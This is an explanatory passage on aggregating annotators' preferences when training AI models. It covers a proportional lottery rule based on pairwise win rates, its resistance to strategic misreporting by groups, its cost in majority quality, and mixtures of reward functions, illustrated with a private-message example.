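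A proportional rule gives each group influence according to its size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, define a group as everyone who shares the same favourite option. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal how large each group is, but they do set an upper limit. If an option wins only 40% of its comparisons against some rival, it can't be the favourite of more than 40% of people. Call the lowest such win rate u. The system then chooses each option at random with probability

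π(i) = u(i) / Σ u(j)

In the earlier example with options X, Y and Z, the rule comes close to proportional. X was the favourite of 60% of annotators, Y of 30% and Z of 10%. Their lowest win rates are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The system divides each by their sum, 1.1, and so picks X 55% of the time, Y 36% and Z 9%. A standard reward model ranks Y first, so a system that maximised its score would always pick Y. With only two options and no noise, the rule is exactly proportional.

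The proportional rule also limits what a group can gain by misreporting. A group with a share s can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + s)/2. This is a weak guarantee for small groups, but the gains were much smaller in a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard training and less than 0.1 under a version of the proportional rule.

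Representing groups proportionally means the system often picks less popular options. The purely proportional form of the rule picks films that beat a random film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for standard training. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee every group some representation and also always choose an option that beats each of the others by majority vote. Their method includes a setting that moves the rule gradually from proportionality towards majority rule.

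A lottery is a poor way to handle a behavioural limit. Without noise, a proportional assistant would open messages in 70% of cases at b = 2, whoever was asking, so it would override group B 70% of the time and fail group A 30% of the time. Proportionality suits cases where variety is itself useful, such as recommending films or writing stories.

Halpern and colleagues set out other ways to use a mixture of policies. They train a small set of reward functions so that the share scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. A system can then sample from the resulting policies, show the user several answers together, combine them into one, or pick the policy that matches a preference the user has stated. For private messages, using the stated preference is the most natural choice because it lets group B refuse without taking anything away from group A. However,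 it would not protect messages from group B that are in group A's inboxes.
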